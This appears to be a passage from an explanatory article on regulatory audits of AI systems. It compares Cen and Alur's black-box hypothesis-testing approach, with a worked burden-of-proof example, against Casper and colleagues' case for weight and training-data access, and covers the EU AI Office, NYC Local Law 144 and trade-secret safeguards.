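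The amendments also gave the power to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can request data or code informally or require them through a binding decision. A company may decline an informal request but mustn't mislead the office. A national authority would still supervise a small firm's hiring tool that uses another company's language model.

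### How much access an auditor needs

Some laws require audits before anyone complains. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for disparate impact before their first use and every year afterwards. The employer must publish a summary.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. A company can grant it without revealing its code or data. The same test works on different kinds of model and keeps working after a model changes. Auditors can also use it before a product's release, and it costs less than the alternatives.

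Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by assuming, for example, that a model treats women and men alike, and abandons that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare the assumption to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for rejecting the assumption determines how often a fair model will fail the audit or an unfair one will pass.

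The choice of presumption can decide a case. Suppose a model passes 50% of men and 45% of women in a test, and the law allows a gap of up to 10 points if the burden is on the company. The second column shows which true gaps are consistent with this test result at the usual 95% level.

| Applicants tested | Likely range of the true gap | If the complainant must prove there is a gap | If the company must prove the gap is under 10 points |
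| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 women and 200 men | −5 to 15 points | Company wins | Complainant wins |
| 20,000 women and 20,000 men | 4 to 6 points | Complainant wins | Company wins |

With the small sample, whoever has the burden of proof loses. A company therefore has a reason to supply more data if it has to prove its case, and less if the presumption favors it.

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors can miss rare failures, and their results depend on which inputs they choose. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests in advance can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal activity, along with "outside-the-box" access to source code, documents, training data, details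 of how a company uses the system, and the results of the company's own tests.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither treats source code as sufficient by itself. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests may not give a wronged person enough evidence for a legal claim, and they would add other access where the audit requires it. Casper and colleagues accept that testing outputs is useful, and call for deeper access when people want closer scrutiny. The papers differ mainly over how much access should be normal. Cen and Alur say full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an auditor who must check many systems can't design a new procedure for each one.

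The evidence needed in a discrimination case depends on what each side has to prove. Matched tests or records of outcomes may be enough at first. The company then has to justify its model, and it already has the weights, the data and its own tests. The applicant needs access to that material to challenge the justification or show that a fairer model was possible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, even the outcome records were hard to get, so a dispute over weights would have been premature.

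Deeper access for auditors does not have to expose a company's secrets, though companies object that it would. Casper and colleagues describe systems that would let an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, and also suggest secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality. The Court of Justice adopted a similar solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person requesting it can see.
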